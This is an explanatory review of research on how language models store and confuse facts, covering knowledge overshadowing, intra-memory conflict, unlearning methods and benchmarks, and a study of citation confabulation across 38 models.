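# Conflicting and overshadowed knowledge in language models, and what it means for unlearning and hallucination

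## How language models store facts, confuse them and are made to forget them

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can answer many factual questions without looking anything up. They also produce hallucinations, which are fluent statements that are false or unsupported. Some hallucinations come from gaps or errors in the text a model learned from. Others occur even though that text contained the right answer, because facts inside the model interfere with one another. A common fact can crowd out a rarer one that resembles it, or different texts can teach the model incompatible answers to the same question. Interference also complicates unlearning, which means changing a model to remove particular information, such as a private person's details, because weakening one fact may also weaken related ones.

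### Facts as probabilities

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a probability for each possible next token. Training adjusts the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers used in that computation, to make the token that came next in the training text slightly more probable. To write an answer, the model picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. For example, given the prompt "The capital of Hungary is", a model will probably produce "Budapest" (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026, *Memory vs. Context?*).

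A model's parametric knowledge is what it can state in this way, with no document in the prompt to copy from. A fact in the weights amounts to a tendency to continue certain prompts in a certain way, so there is no entry for Budapest that someone could find and delete. *What Should LLMs Forget* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) bases its definition of a fact on this tendency. When asked for Stephen King's first published novel, a model may begin with the ordinary English words "Stephen King's first published novel is". The fact lies in how the model then divides its probability between "Carrie" and every other token.

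A model can produce a fact under one prompt and fail to produce it under another. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, measured how often this happens with 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and 13 models. They counted a fact as encoded if the model usually produced it when given the source article's text up to the answer. They counted it as known only if the model also answered four questions about it, two of them in reverse. For example, a model may be able to say where Oasis played their first gig but not which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95–98% of the facts but could not recall 25–33% without a reasoning step. Part of that gap follows from the definitions, since "known" requires four successes and "encoded" only one. Still, when the models reasoned before answering, they recovered 40–65% of the facts they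 had encoded but could not recall directly, so much of their apparent ignorance was a failure to retrieve facts they had stored.

### Four ways to get a fact wrong

Suppose Tomas Verl wrote the music for a famous film, *The Salt Road*, and Ilse Maren wrote the music for an obscure stage play of the same name. (All the names are invented.) A user asks a language model who wrote the music for the play, and the model gives a wrong name. The mistake could have any of four causes.

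The model may never have learned the fact. If no training text mentions the play's music, the model produces a plausible name based only on what composers' names generally look like.

The model may have learned the fact too weakly. If a single theatre programme names Maren, training on it raises the probability of her name a little, but not above that of other likely names. Because this kind of learning is a matter of degree, *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) plots recall against the number of times a fact has appeared in training, rather than looking for a moment at which the model has learned it. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found a correlation of 0.93 between the logarithm of a fact's frequency and the probability of correct recall in OLMo, a model whose training data are public. But *LMEnt* (2025), which tracked facts through training, found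 that models also lose facts they had learned earlier, and that frequency alone did not explain which ones.

Or a more frequent fact may overshadow it. In this case, dozens of texts name Maren as the composer for the stage version, enough for the model to learn the fact if nothing competed with it, but thousands name Verl as the composer of the film. Asked about the stage version, the model answers "Tomas Verl". The words "stage version" should have changed the answer but did not. Every sentence in the training data was true, but the model has combined parts of two of them into a false one, an error called an amalgamated hallucination. Unlike weak learning, this error depends on the competing fact. If the film were removed from the training data and the texts about Maren were left unchanged, the model would answer correctly.

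Finally, the model may have learned contradictory claims. Some texts credit the stage music to Maren and others to Piet Oland. Following the question more closely wouldn't help the model, because no word in it indicates which name is right. The model has some tendency towards each name, and the phrasing of the question or random sampling may determine which one it gives.

A test that only marks answers right or wrong cannot tell these histories apart, but the probabilities behind the answers reveal more. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) and *Knowing Without Naming* (2026) survey earlier work in which researchers read correct answers from a model's internal states while its output was wrong, and found hallucinations in which the model still assigned probability to the correct answer. One experiment shows that a model can lose the ability to state a fact well before the fact has left its weights.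 *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) taught a model facts one after another, then examined those it could no longer give in answer to any test question. Among these, facts taught by repeating a statement had kept about 69% of the rise in log-probability produced by the original training. When the model failed on such a fact, about two thirds of its answers gave the newest fact instead.

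### Three kinds of knowledge conflict

The contradiction over Maren and Oland is one example of a knowledge conflict. *Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2024) classifies these conflicts by where the conflicting information comes from.

In a context-memory conflict, the prompt contradicts what the model has stored in its weights. For example, a model trained before the summer of 2026 may have stored Argentina as football's world champions, while the prompt contains a news report of Spain beating them in the final. In an inter-context conflict, two documents in the prompt contradict each other, as search results often do. In an intra-memory conflict, the weights store both of the contradictory claims. The subject here is intra-memory conflict and overshadowing, in which the weights also store both competing facts, but the facts are compatible.

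Xu and colleagues identify intra-memory conflict by a model's differing answers to questions that mean the same thing. They trace it to inconsistent training text, randomness in how models pick tokens, and later edits of single facts that work only for some phrasings. But differing answers don't always indicate conflict, because a model that knows nothing about a subject will also change its answer from one attempt to the next. The following sections use the narrower definition in *Where Knowledge Collides* (Pham, Borkakoty and Hou, 2026), that the weights encode inconsistent information about the same subject. Pham and colleagues found only two notable earlier studies of this kind of conflict, whereas the literature on context-memory conflict is large.

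Findings from that larger literature may not carry over, because a prompt is easier for an experimenter to change than a model's memory. Even the results on prompts are unstable. Fouilhé and colleagues tested 31 models on false statements such as "The capital of Poland is London" and found that rewording the question alone could shift a model's reliance on its memory by up to 95 percentage points. *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (Li, Chen and Tong, 2025) examined attention heads, the small units in a model's layers that move information between words. Earlier work had divided these into heads that favour the prompt and heads that favour memory. The paper identified the four heads that most strongly favoured the prompt when it contained one false sentence, and found that two of them favoured memory when the prompt contained a coherent false passage.

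### What it means to unlearn

People want language models to unlearn information for several reasons. European Union data protection law gives people a right to have personal data erased, publishers object to models that reproduce their texts, and developers worry about knowledge that could help someone build a weapon.

The usual definition of unlearning divides the training data into a forget set, which holds the material to remove, and a retain set, which holds everything else. The ideal result is the model that would have come from training from scratch on the retain set alone. In *SoK*, Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025) express this as a minimisation problem, where the goal is to find the model whose output distribution is closest to the retrained model's, among those a method can reach. Such a model would reveal as little as possible of the forget set and answer everything else as before.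 Retraining a large model for every request costs too much, so nearly all methods modify the existing model. Researchers train the ideal model only in small experiments, for comparison.

Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, point out that even retraining, the ideal form of unlearning, removes only the chosen texts. A model that never saw a copyrighted picture of Spiderman may still be able to draw Spiderman from what it learned elsewhere.

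The definition therefore gives different results depending on whether someone wants to remove a source or a fact. In *DUSK*, Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025) imagine a newspaper report of an earthquake in Tokyo that Wikipedia also describes. If the newspaper withdraws its article, the model should lose the article's wording and whatever only the article reported, but it should still know about the earthquake, as a model retrained without the article would. To test this, they wrote five documents about 120 invented professors. Sixty of the professors appear in all five documents, and each document adds twelve of its own. Unlearning one document should remove what the model knows about its twelve professors and preserve what it knows about the shared sixty. Most of the nine methods they tried could remove the document's wording, but they often failed to erase the knowledge found only in that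 document without damaging the shared knowledge.

To remove a fact, by contrast, every text that states it belongs in the forget set, and even that may not be enough. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) uses a stricter standard, "deep unlearning", under which the model must also be unable to infer the fact from what it retains. A model that no longer links Maren directly to the play, but still encodes her as the only woman who ever composed for the theatre that staged it, might fail that standard.

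Unlearning requests can also include facts the model never learned. *Confess What You Know* (2026) applied unlearning to a mixture of facts that a model had memorised and facts it had never seen. The unseen facts caused most of the rise in loss on retained text. Lowering the probability of a memorised fact had little effect on anything else, but when there was no specific memory to weaken, the same training changed weights that the retained text also depended on. It is therefore important to know which of the four histories a wrong or unwanted answer has before any unlearning starts.

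### The main families of methods

The experiments below repeatedly use five methods. Most versions add a term that preserves performance on the retain set, so the table shows only how each method treats the forget set.

| Method | Objective on the forget set |
|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | Lower the probability of the true answer, without limit |
| Negative preference optimization (NPO) | Lower that probability relative to the original model, with a push that fades as it falls |
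| Refusal training | Raise the probability of a reply such as "I don't know" |
| Counterfactual tuning | Raise the probability of an invented answer |
| Representation misdirection (RMU) | Move the model's internal representation of the text towards a random vector |

Gradient ascent runs ordinary training backwards. Training minimises the average of −log p, where p is the probability of the correct text, and gradient ascent minimises the average of log p. This average has no lower bound, because log p falls without limit as p approaches zero. In *Negative Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) showed that the updates from an example do not shrink once the model has forgotten it. The weights therefore keep changing, and the model soon produces gibberish on every subject, which they called catastrophic collapse.

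Their remedy, NPO, uses the ratio r of p to its value in the original model. It minimises the average of (2/β) · log(1 + r^β), where β is a positive number that the experimenter sets. The resulting gradient equals that of gradient ascent multiplied by 2r^β / (1 + r^β). This multiplier starts at 1, because r is 1 at the start. With β = 1, it falls to about 0.02 once the probability has dropped to a hundredth of its original value, so that example has little further effect on training. As β approaches zero, the multiplier stays near 1 and NPO becomes gradient ascent.

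Refusal training and counterfactual tuning minimize the same loss, −log of the probability of a replacement answer, and differ only in which replacement they use. When asked about the stage music, a model should decline to answer after refusal training, and might name "Anders Pell" after counterfactual tuning. Counterfactual tuning therefore teaches the model a second answer to a question it could already answer, which is also how one would create an intra-memory conflict.

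RMU, an unlearning method from 2024, changes the intermediate vectors that a model computes for each token. It trains the model to move the vectors for forget-set tokens toward c·u, where u is a random unit vector and c is a constant (*Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*, 2025). A second loss term keeps the vectors for retain-set text close to those of the original model (*Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, 2026).

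In their survey, Ren and colleagues class refusal training, counterfactual tuning and RMU as suppression, because these methods are meant to change the model's behaviour even if the knowledge remains inside it. Gradient ascent and NPO are meant to remove the knowledge, but the survey cites a growing body of work in which they also behave like suppression.

### TOFU and RWKU

Many unlearning researchers test their methods on TOFU (Task of Fictitious Unlearning). Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 invent 200 authors, with twenty questions and answers about each. They trained models on all 200 and then tried to make the models forget 2, 10 or 20 of them. Because the authors are fictitious, the models could only have learned about them from this training, and the researchers could train a comparison model that had never seen the authors to be forgotten. None of the four baseline methods,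 which included gradient ascent and refusal training, came close to the comparison model without badly damaging the model in other ways. Zhang and colleagues later did better with NPO, getting reasonable results even when the model had to forget half of the data.

When Maini and colleagues made Llama-2-7B forget 10 invented authors by combining gradient ascent with training on the retain set, its answers about the other invented authors got much worse. Its answers about real authors worsened less, and its general world knowledge hardly changed. The researchers took this pattern as a sign of "knowledge entanglement", in which a model stores related material in shared form. The evidence is indirect because they measured the model's answers and not its internals. Later work has tried to measure entanglement itself.

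TOFU does not capture the difference between famous and obscure facts, because its invented authors all appear equally often in training. The TOFU paper doubts that forgetting a former president or a pop star is a meaningful goal, and expects erasure requests to concern people who appear in few documents. RWKU, a benchmark of real-world knowledge, does test famous people. As Jeung and colleagues describe it, RWKU targets facts about 200 of them and supplies neither a forget set nor a retain set of training texts. Its tests include adversarial prompts meant to recover the facts, and checks on reasoning, truthfulness and fluency. This setup is closer to what a developer with a finished model would face, but it lacks TOFU's comparison with a model retrained without the targeted texts, because nobody can list every text that mentions a celebrity.

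## Experiments in which frequent facts drown out rare ones

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, start from a model that answers "Kim Jong Un" when a user asks for a famous singer in North Korea. Texts about North Korea mention Kim so often that the country's name alone makes the model likely to produce his, and the word "singer" changes this too little. In their illustration, a model with 7 billion weights correctly names Hyon Song-wol, who is a singer. A model with 13 billion weights answers Kim, and so does the smaller one if the question also describes the country's political system. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models*, had coined the term "knowledge overshadowing" for such errors a year earlier. (Yuji Zhang led both studies. The NPO paper is by a different Zhang.)

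In the 2024 study, Zhang and colleagues looked for the error in OLMo-7B by asking it for people who met two conditions at once, and counted the relevant combinations of words in its training data, Dolma. When they asked for outstanding female AI scientists, it named Fei-Fei Li, who fits, but also Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, who are men. Its list of male nurses included a footballer and a woman. In that case, the common combination had 112,177 mentions in the data and the rare one had 5,124, a ratio of about 22 to 1. Its list of famous homosexual marriages included Barack and Michelle Obama, and there the counts were 15,446 and 4,045. Asked who was *not* a theoretical physicist known for the theory of relativity, it named Albert Einstein, although affirmative mentions outnumbered negative ones by only 1.6 to 1.

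These examples show what the error looks like, but they are weak evidence about its cause. There are only five, and most of the lists also contain correct names, so OLMo did not completely ignore the rarer condition. The count for female AI scientists is 431 to 0, which would mean the data contained no rarer fact to overshadow. Since OLMo did name Li, the count must have missed texts about her. To find out whether imbalance causes the error, the researchers had to control the imbalance themselves.

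### Measuring overshadowing

The notation describes two competing facts whose prompts share the words X. The frequent prompt adds the distinguishing words x_a and has the answer Y_a, while the rare prompt adds x_b and has the answer Y_b. For example, "Happy New" continues with "Year" and "Happy Groundhog" with "Day". The shared word is "Happy", and only "Groundhog" marks the rarer case. Overshadowing occurs when the model is given X with x_b but answers Y_a.

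The measure of overshadowing is the relative hallucination rate, R:

R = p(Y_a | X, x_b) / p(Y_a | X, x_a)

The numerator is how often the model gives the frequent answer, Y_a, to the rare question, and the denominator is how often it gives Y_a to the frequent question. Without the denominator, a model that had learned neither fact would seem free of overshadowing, because it would rarely answer Y_a.

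A model that always follows the distinguishing words never answers the rare question with Y_a, so its R is 0. A model that ignores those words gives both questions the same answers. If its training data contain m frequent statements and n rare ones, its best guess for either question is Y_a with probability m/(m + n). R is therefore 1 at any ratio of m to n, whether 2 to 1 (0.667/0.667) or 100 to 1 (0.990/0.990).

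It also nearly cancels out for partial neglect. If a model ignores the distinguishing words half the time and answers correctly otherwise, its R is 0.48 at 10 to 1 and 0.50 at 100 to 1. If R climbs much more steeply than that as the imbalance grows, the model must be ignoring the distinguishing words more often.

### Fine-tuning on unbalanced facts

In 2024, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned five models, training them further on questions and answers about invented events so that the models could not rely on what they already knew. One question was when Rickard Macleod had conducted groundbreaking research in psychology, and the answer was 2028. The researchers assigned random future years as answers and made one answer 10, 25, 50 or 100 times as common as another. The table gives R for these questions about time.

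| Model | 10:1 | 25:1 | 50:1 | 100:1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 45.7% | 50.4% | 58.8% | 70.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 36.6% | 43.0% | 55.2% | 59.4% |
| GPT-J-6B | 24.0% | 29.2% | 34.6% | 45.9% |
| Phi-2 (2.8B) | 23.1% | 37.5% | 42.8% | 50.1% |
| Pythia-410M | 16.5% | 19.4% | 21.6% | 26.3% |

R rose at every step for every model, and by far more than constant neglect would produce. It also rose for questions about where events happened, from 51.2 to 74.4% in Llama-2-7B and from 28.8 to 76.0% in GPT-J. When the rare question differed from the frequent one by the word "not", R was already 72.7% for Llama-2-7B at a ratio of 10 to 1. The models may have had this weakness before the experiment, since language models often overlook negation.

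When the researchers replaced the sentences with random sequences of tokens, which have no meaning that could help or mislead a model, R was even higher. For Llama-2-7B it was 78.5, 86.2, 96.3 and 100.0% at the four ratios, so at 100 to 1 the model gave the frequent answer to the rare question as often as it did to the frequent question. The exact levels are less reliable than the trend. For Phi-2, the main results on random sequences range from 72.5 to 99.0%, but the baseline rates in the same paper's test of remedies range from 37.6 to 47.8% at the same four ratios.

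In these experiments, a frequent "fact" can be several different facts that share an answer. In the 2025 version of the location task, the frequent side of one group consists of five different events that all have the answer "Dubai", and the rare side is a sixth event with the answer "Istanbul". The answers are arbitrary, and one of the Dubai events is even about a man who "moved to Paris". The model has to learn an exception to the rule that questions of this form have the answer "Dubai". This differs from the earlier example of *The Salt Road*, where thousands of texts repeat that Tomas Verl wrote the film's music. Other tasks in the 2025 study are closer to that example. In one, many rewordings of "8 is less than 11" compete with fewer statements that 9.8 is greater than 9.11. In another, the proverb "actions speak louder than words" competes with an instruction to end it with "thoughts".

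The 2025 design separates overshadowing from weak learning because it varies only the number of frequent statements competing with each rare one. Each group contained one rare statement whatever the ratio, and the models went through the data 40 times, so they were trained on each rare statement 40 times whether the ratio was 2 to 1 or 100 to 1.

### The log-linear law

In their 2025 study, Zhang and colleagues turned these trends into a formula. They again built sentences from random tokens, and this time they varied three quantities. Popularity, P, is the ratio m/n. Length, L, is the number of tokens in the rare question's shared and distinguishing words, divided by the number in its distinguishing words alone. In "A famous singer in North Korea is", one word distinguishes and six are shared, so L is 7, counting words as tokens. Adding the clause about the political system raises L to 18.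 Size, S, is the number of weights in the model, from 160 million to 13 billion. They changed one quantity at a time and otherwise kept P and L at 5.

R rose in roughly a straight line against the logarithm of each quantity:

R(P) = α · log(P / P_c)

R(L) = β · log(L / L_c)

R(S) = γ · log(S / S_c)

The constants α, β and γ set the slopes, and P_c, L_c and S_c are where the lines reach zero. Under this law, raising the ratio from 5:1 to 10:1 adds as much to R as raising it from 50:1 to 100:1. Length matters, intuitively, because a single distinguishing word has less influence on the answer when more shared words surround it.

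Zhang and colleagues say they trained the models from scratch, but the settings they list are for fine-tuning, so some models may have started with knowledge of real language. The size of the random corpus is also unclear, because both the preprint and the published version give 19.6 million tokens in the text and 1.96 million in a table. The larger figure is more plausible, given the number and length of the sentences. The published design has six ratios, six lengths and 100 groups for each combination, which produces 118,800 sentences, close to the 118,000 reported. At the stated lengths, these sentences would average at least 33 tokens with their answers, for a total of at least 3.9 million tokens, well above 1.96 million.

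The 2024 results for Llama-2-7B on event times allow a rough check of the law. A straight line in log P through the end points, 45.7% at 10 to 1 and 70.5% at 100 to 1, rises by 24.8 percentage points for every tenfold increase in P. At 25 to 1 it gives 45.7 + 24.8 × log₁₀(2.5) = 55.6%, and at 50 to 1 it gives 63.0%. The model scored 50.4% and 58.8%, about five and four percentage points lower. R also rose faster as the imbalance grew, by 8.4 percentage points from 25 to 50 and by 11.7 from 50 to 100, whereas under the law each doubling adds the same amount. These differences are modest, and a line fitted to all four measurements comes within three percentage points of each. Phi-2's result at 25 to 1 is above the line through its end points, at 37.5% compared with 33.8%. A logarithm is a fair summary over this range, but four measurements per model are too few to distinguish it from other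 rising curves.

The law has to fail at high enough ratios, because a logarithm grows without limit but R cannot exceed 1 when the model always gives the frequent answer to the question it belongs to. The line for Llama-2-7B would pass 100% at about 1,550 to 1, and a famous fact can easily outnumber an obscure one by more than that. Mistral-7B came close to the ceiling much earlier on the random sequences of 2024, scoring 99.8% at 50 to 1. The random data used to fit the law gave lower values, roughly between 20 and 60%, so the ceiling did not affect the fitted lines.

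They then used these lines to predict R for models fine-tuned on ordinary language. They tested the effect of size on three tasks, popularity on three others and length on mixtures of tasks. The relative error (the gap between prediction and observation, divided by the observation) averaged 8.0%. For an observed rate of 50%, an error of that size is four percentage points.

Zhang and colleagues present the law as a way to estimate hallucination before training a model, but predicting R for a new task would first require some measurements from that task. The observed rates depend heavily on the task. Across similar model sizes, they run from about 15 to 35% for locations and from about 35 to 60% for negation. No single line can fit both closely, so the constants must differ between tasks. The low error supports the narrower claim that the logarithmic shape carries over from random tokens to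 real sentences.

### The effect of model size

Both papers conclude that larger models show more overshadowing, which would make it one of the few faults that get worse as models improve. The comparison across the five fine-tuned models can't isolate the effect of size, because the models also differ in design and training data. Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B have the highest rates on event times and Pythia-410M the lowest, which fits the conclusion. But Phi-2 had a higher rate than GPT-J at three of the four ratios, with fewer than half as many weights.

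The Pythia models make a better test, because their developers gave them all a common design. Here are the 2024 results for random sequences.

| Pythia model | 10:1 | 25:1 | 50:1 | 100:1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160M | 46.6% | 74.2% | 92.6% | 95.8% | 77.3% |
| 410M | 57.4% | 76.3% | 88.8% | 92.4% | 78.7% |
| 1B | 38.9% | 80.3% | 94.7% | 99.5% | 78.4% |
| 1.4B | 66.3% | 71.1% | 87.8% | 88.2% | 78.4% |
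| 2.8B | 63.4% | 85.1% | 87.0% | 92.7% | 82.1% |

The averages rise by less than five points as model size increases 17-fold, and nearly all of that rise comes from the largest model. At ratios of 50 to 1 and 100 to 1, the smallest model scored higher than the largest. Phi-2, which is as large as the largest Pythia model, averaged 88.7% and differs from it by more than the Pythia models differ from one another. The size effect in these data is weak at best, and a later test of 38 models on scholarly references suggests the opposite effect.

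### The over-generalization account

Both papers explain overshadowing as over-generalization. A model generalizes when it applies a pattern from its training examples to new cases, which it must do to answer unfamiliar questions. In this account, the model learns that the shared words lead to Y_a, because that pattern fits most of the examples, and then applies it to the rare question too.

Imbalance would encourage this by weakening the training pressure to learn the exception. A model that ignores the distinguishing words and answers Y_a with probability m/(m + n) has an average loss, −log p, of 0.30 at 10 to 1 and 0.056 at 100 to 1, using natural logarithms. Learning to use those words could reduce the loss by at most that amount, so the pressure is about a fifth as strong at the higher ratio.

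Zhang and colleagues looked for direct evidence in 2024 by measuring the gradient signal-to-noise ratio, which is high when different training examples push the weights in the same direction. Earlier work had linked a high ratio to good generalization. The ratio and R tended to rise together as the researchers increased the imbalance or the length of the shared words. R also rose when they increased weight decay, a standard setting that shrinks the weights during training and usually improves generalization. These results fit the account, although a setting could raise both quantities without one causing the other.

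The 2025 paper compares overshadowing to memorization. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues found in 2022 that the share of training text a model can reproduce also grows with the logarithm of repetition, length and model size. On this reading, models first memorize frequent statements and then apply them too widely. The parallel is suggestive, but both patterns could also arise if larger models learned frequent facts faster than rare ones.

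### The generalization bound

Both papers also offer a mathematical argument. It gives an upper limit on the error that a model will make on new examples of the frequent fact, given its error on the training examples. Up to a constant factor, the limit is:

error on new examples ≤ error in training + 2μC + √(log(1/δ) / 2m)

C is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the functions the model can compute can fit pure noise. If a model can fit anything, its success in training is weaker evidence that it will succeed on new examples. The factor μ measures how sharply the loss can change when the model's output changes. The last term allows for an unrepresentative sample of examples, where m is the number of frequent examples and δ is the accepted chance that the limit fails.

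Zhang and colleagues start from a textbook generalization bound that contains the complexity of the loss. They replace that complexity with μC, because the loss changes by at most μ times the change in the model's output. For next-token prediction, assuming that the distinguishing part is a single token, they derive an expression for μ that shrinks as L grows. The last term of the bound shrinks as m grows. With δ at 0.05, it falls from 0.39 for 10 examples to 0.12 for 100. The bound therefore gives a stronger guarantee of generalization for more frequent facts and longer shared phrases, which are also the conditions in which R was higher.

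That correspondence does not prove overshadowing, because the bound concerns only the frequent fact and does not include the rare question or its answer. A model that had learned both the rule and its exception would satisfy the bound with an R of 0, and a model that applied the rule to everything could satisfy it with an R of 1. A smaller bound on the error also does not mean that the error itself is smaller.

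The bound also does not produce the law. Its last term falls with the square root of m, not with a logarithm, and model size is not a variable in it. Size could enter only through C, which is generally larger for models that can compute more functions. The guarantee would then be weaker for larger models, so by the papers' own reasoning they should over-generalize less, but under the law, R rises with size.

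### Overshadowing during training

Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Pierce the Mists, Greet the Sky*, measured the same ratio R after every pass through the data. They trained four Pythia models, with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights, on random sequences modelled on those of the 2025 study. Each statement had four shared tokens, one distinguishing token and a one-token answer, and the frequent answer was 5, 25 or 100 times as common as the rare one. In many runs, the models first gave the frequent answer to almost every rare question and later learned the exceptions, so R climbed to nearly 100% early in training and then fell to 0%. A single measurement at the end of training would have missed those early errors.

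Huang and colleagues attribute this to a change in which statements cause most of the loss. At first the model gets everything wrong, and since most statements are frequent ones, they account for most of the loss and training concentrates on them. Once the model has learned them, the rare statements account for most of the remaining loss. This agrees with the calculation above, where frequent statements outnumber rare ones 100 to 1 and the rare question causes about 82% of the remaining loss for a model that ignores the distinguishing words. In the experiments, R began to fall as the rare statements' share of the loss approached its peak.

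In these experiments, larger models started to overshadow sooner but also recovered sooner, so whether size looks harmful depends on when it is measured. A higher imbalance also led to faster recovery, which seems to contradict the law for P. This is partly because Huang and colleagues kept the total number of tokens fixed, so a higher ratio left fewer exceptions to learn. At six tokens per statement, a corpus of 2.6 million tokens holds about 72,000 exceptions at a ratio of 5 to 1 but only about 4,300 at 100 to 1. Zhang and colleagues instead kept the number of exceptions the same and added frequent statements.

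It is unclear why R stayed high after 40 passes in one set of experiments and fell to zero in the other. Both sets used the same learning rate and, for the Pythia models, the same batch size. The number of passes or the structure of the data may explain the difference. The fall to zero does show that overshadowing need not be permanent, even at 100 to 1, if the model is trained on the rare statement enough times.

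Huang and colleagues suggest that in a corpus of trillions of tokens, the many rare facts never receive enough training for the model to recover. Consistent with this, recovery took longer when the corpus was larger, and longer still when they fine-tuned models on invented facts in ordinary English. In one group of these facts, the "Starfire Crystal Engine" has the energy output "Pure Nova" under five conditions and "Quantum Flux" only during a cold ignition. But these corpora held at most 26 million tokens, so applying the results to trillions is a large extrapolation.

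### Evidence from newer models

The models in these controlled experiments date from 2021 to 2023, and the largest has 13 billion weights. Zhang and colleagues give only single examples for larger and newer systems. DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion weights, named Kaplan as the author of a paper whose title begins with "Scaling Laws". Yi Tay and others wrote that paper, and the error apparently arose because Jared Kaplan wrote a better-known one on the same subject. Qwen named Yoshua Bengio as a famous African researcher in machine learning.

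GPT-4o received two versions of a question about Schrödinger's cat, a thought experiment in which a cat in a sealed box has an even chance of being alive. In both versions, the cat was dead before it went into the box. GPT-4o gave the chance of finding it alive as 0% when the question was short, but 50% when the question first listed the contents of the box. Zhang and colleagues attribute the change to length, since the word "dead" made up a smaller part of the longer question. But the longer version also looked more like the original thought experiment, and that alone could have produced the standard answer. Zhang and colleagues could not vary or calculate P for these systems because the developers do not publish the training data.

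## A test of 38 models on scholarly references

The log-linear law links larger models to more overshadowing, but the experiments behind it used artificial data and models with at most 13 billion weights. *Predictable Confabulations* (Smith, Shock and colleagues, 2026) tested what 38 existing models had learned from ordinary training data and found that larger models recall facts better.

They asked each model for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, divided into six groups, each ordered from broad to narrow. The education group starts with "education", which has 5.9 million works in the scholarly database OpenAlex, and ends with "school dropout prevention in rural areas", which has 32. The researchers used these counts as a proxy for how often a topic appears in training data, which they could not inspect. The models returned 8,913 of the 9,120 references requested.

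### Scoring a reference

SourceVerify, an automated service, searched for each reference in OpenAlex, Google Scholar, Google Books and registries of digital identifiers, then compared five fields. The title and identifier each have a weight of 0.25, the authors 0.20, and the year and venue 0.15 each. A field scores 1 if it matches, 0.5 or 0.75 if it partly matches, 0 if the service cannot confirm it and −1 if it conflicts with the record. The authenticity score is the weighted average over the fields that the reference contains, and a negative average is set to 0. For example, a reference with the right title, authors and journal but the wrong year and no identifier scores (0.25 + 0.20 + 0.15 − 0.15) / 0.75 = 0.60.

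The language model Kimi K2 then rated each reference's relevance to the topic as 1, 0.5 or 0. Quality is authenticity multiplied by relevance. Kimi K2 was one of the 38 models tested, but not one of the 16 in the main analysis.

To check the authenticity scores, four people rated 288 of the references, and SourceVerify's results matched 94.4% of their 301 ratings. All 17 disagreements concerned real papers that the service had failed to confirm, and each of those references contained some error, such as a wrong co-author. The service never accepted an invented reference in this sample. Smith co-founded SourceVerify, so these figures exclude his ratings. The relevance ratings are less reliable, because human raters often disagreed with Kimi K2 about whether a reference was fully or partly relevant. However, changing the value of a partial rating hardly affected the ranking of the models.

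### The fitted curve

The main analysis covers 16 dense models, which use all their weights for every token, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families. They have between 1 billion and 405 billion weights. The best-fitting formula is:

quality = σ(1.48 · log₁₀ P + 0.46 · log₁₀ S − 5.19)

P is the number of weights, which must be in billions for the constants to make sense. S is the number of works on the topic, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. For a topic with 10,000 works, the formula predicts a quality of 0.12 for a model with 8 billion weights and 0.35 for one with 70 billion.

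Model size alone explains 42% of the variance in quality across the 384 combinations of model and topic, and adding topic frequency raises this to 60%. Much of the rest probably reflects differences in training, since Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 models, both with 8 billion weights, averaged 0.32 and 0.05.

The paper also reports that the explained variance rises to 74–94% within individual families. But those figures come from straight-line fits of each model's average quality against size alone, with only three to six models per family. Averaging over topics removes most of the variation included in the 60% calculation. When Smith and colleagues fitted the averages of all 16 models in the same way, size explained 79% of the variance, so separating the families improves the fit less than the comparison with 60% suggests.

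Frequency also mattered outside the main analysis, where quality tended to be higher for topics with more published works in 37 of the 38 models. The weakest models often repeated a few familiar names. Eight of the nine political science references from Llama 3.2 1B were to Robert Dahl's famous book *Polyarchy*, with different years. Qwen3 8B gave "Smith" as a first author in all 24 topics.

### The signal-to-noise account

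Smith and colleagues explain the curve through superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions. Suppose each fact corresponds to a direction in a space of N dimensions. If there are more facts than dimensions, the directions cannot all be perpendicular, so reading out one fact also picks up a little of the others. Two random directions typically overlap by about 1/√N, which is 0.01 for 10,000 dimensions and 0.005 for 40,000. Larger models have more dimensions, so they have less of this noise.

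Frequency affects the other side of the comparison. Each time a fact appears in training, its own signal gets stronger. If the signal grows as a power b of the fact's frequency f, the model recalls the fact when:

f^b > 1/√N

The rarest facts fall below this threshold first, and a larger model can recover some of them by lowering it.

Within a topic, the frequency of the k-th most common fact is roughly proportional to k^(−a), where a is about 1.23 in OpenAlex. Substituting this into the threshold gives the number of facts the model can recall, which grows as a power of P times a power of S if N is a power of P and fact frequency is a power of S. The logarithm of this product is a weighted sum of log P and log S, as in the formula. Smith and colleagues chose the sigmoid because it keeps quality between 0 and 1.

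The fitted constants combine these assumptions, so the data cannot be used to test them separately. The assumption that all facts overlap equally is also doubtful. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites theoretical work in which most of the interference affects rare features.

The account does predict that small models will recall only the best-known papers. The median correctly recalled paper had 2,419 citations for Llama 3.1 8B and 806 for the 405B version. This supports the role of frequency, but any account in which common facts are easier to learn would predict the same pattern.

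### How much size makes up for rarity

In straight-line fits, quality rose by about 0.22 for each tenfold increase in size among the Llama models, and by about 0.08 for each tenfold increase in topic frequency across families. Making a topic 100 times rarer therefore lowers quality by about 2 × 0.08 = 0.16. To make up for that, a model must be 10^(0.16 / 0.22), or about five, times larger. The sigmoid fit gives a similar answer of 10^(2 × 0.46 / 1.48), or about four, times larger.

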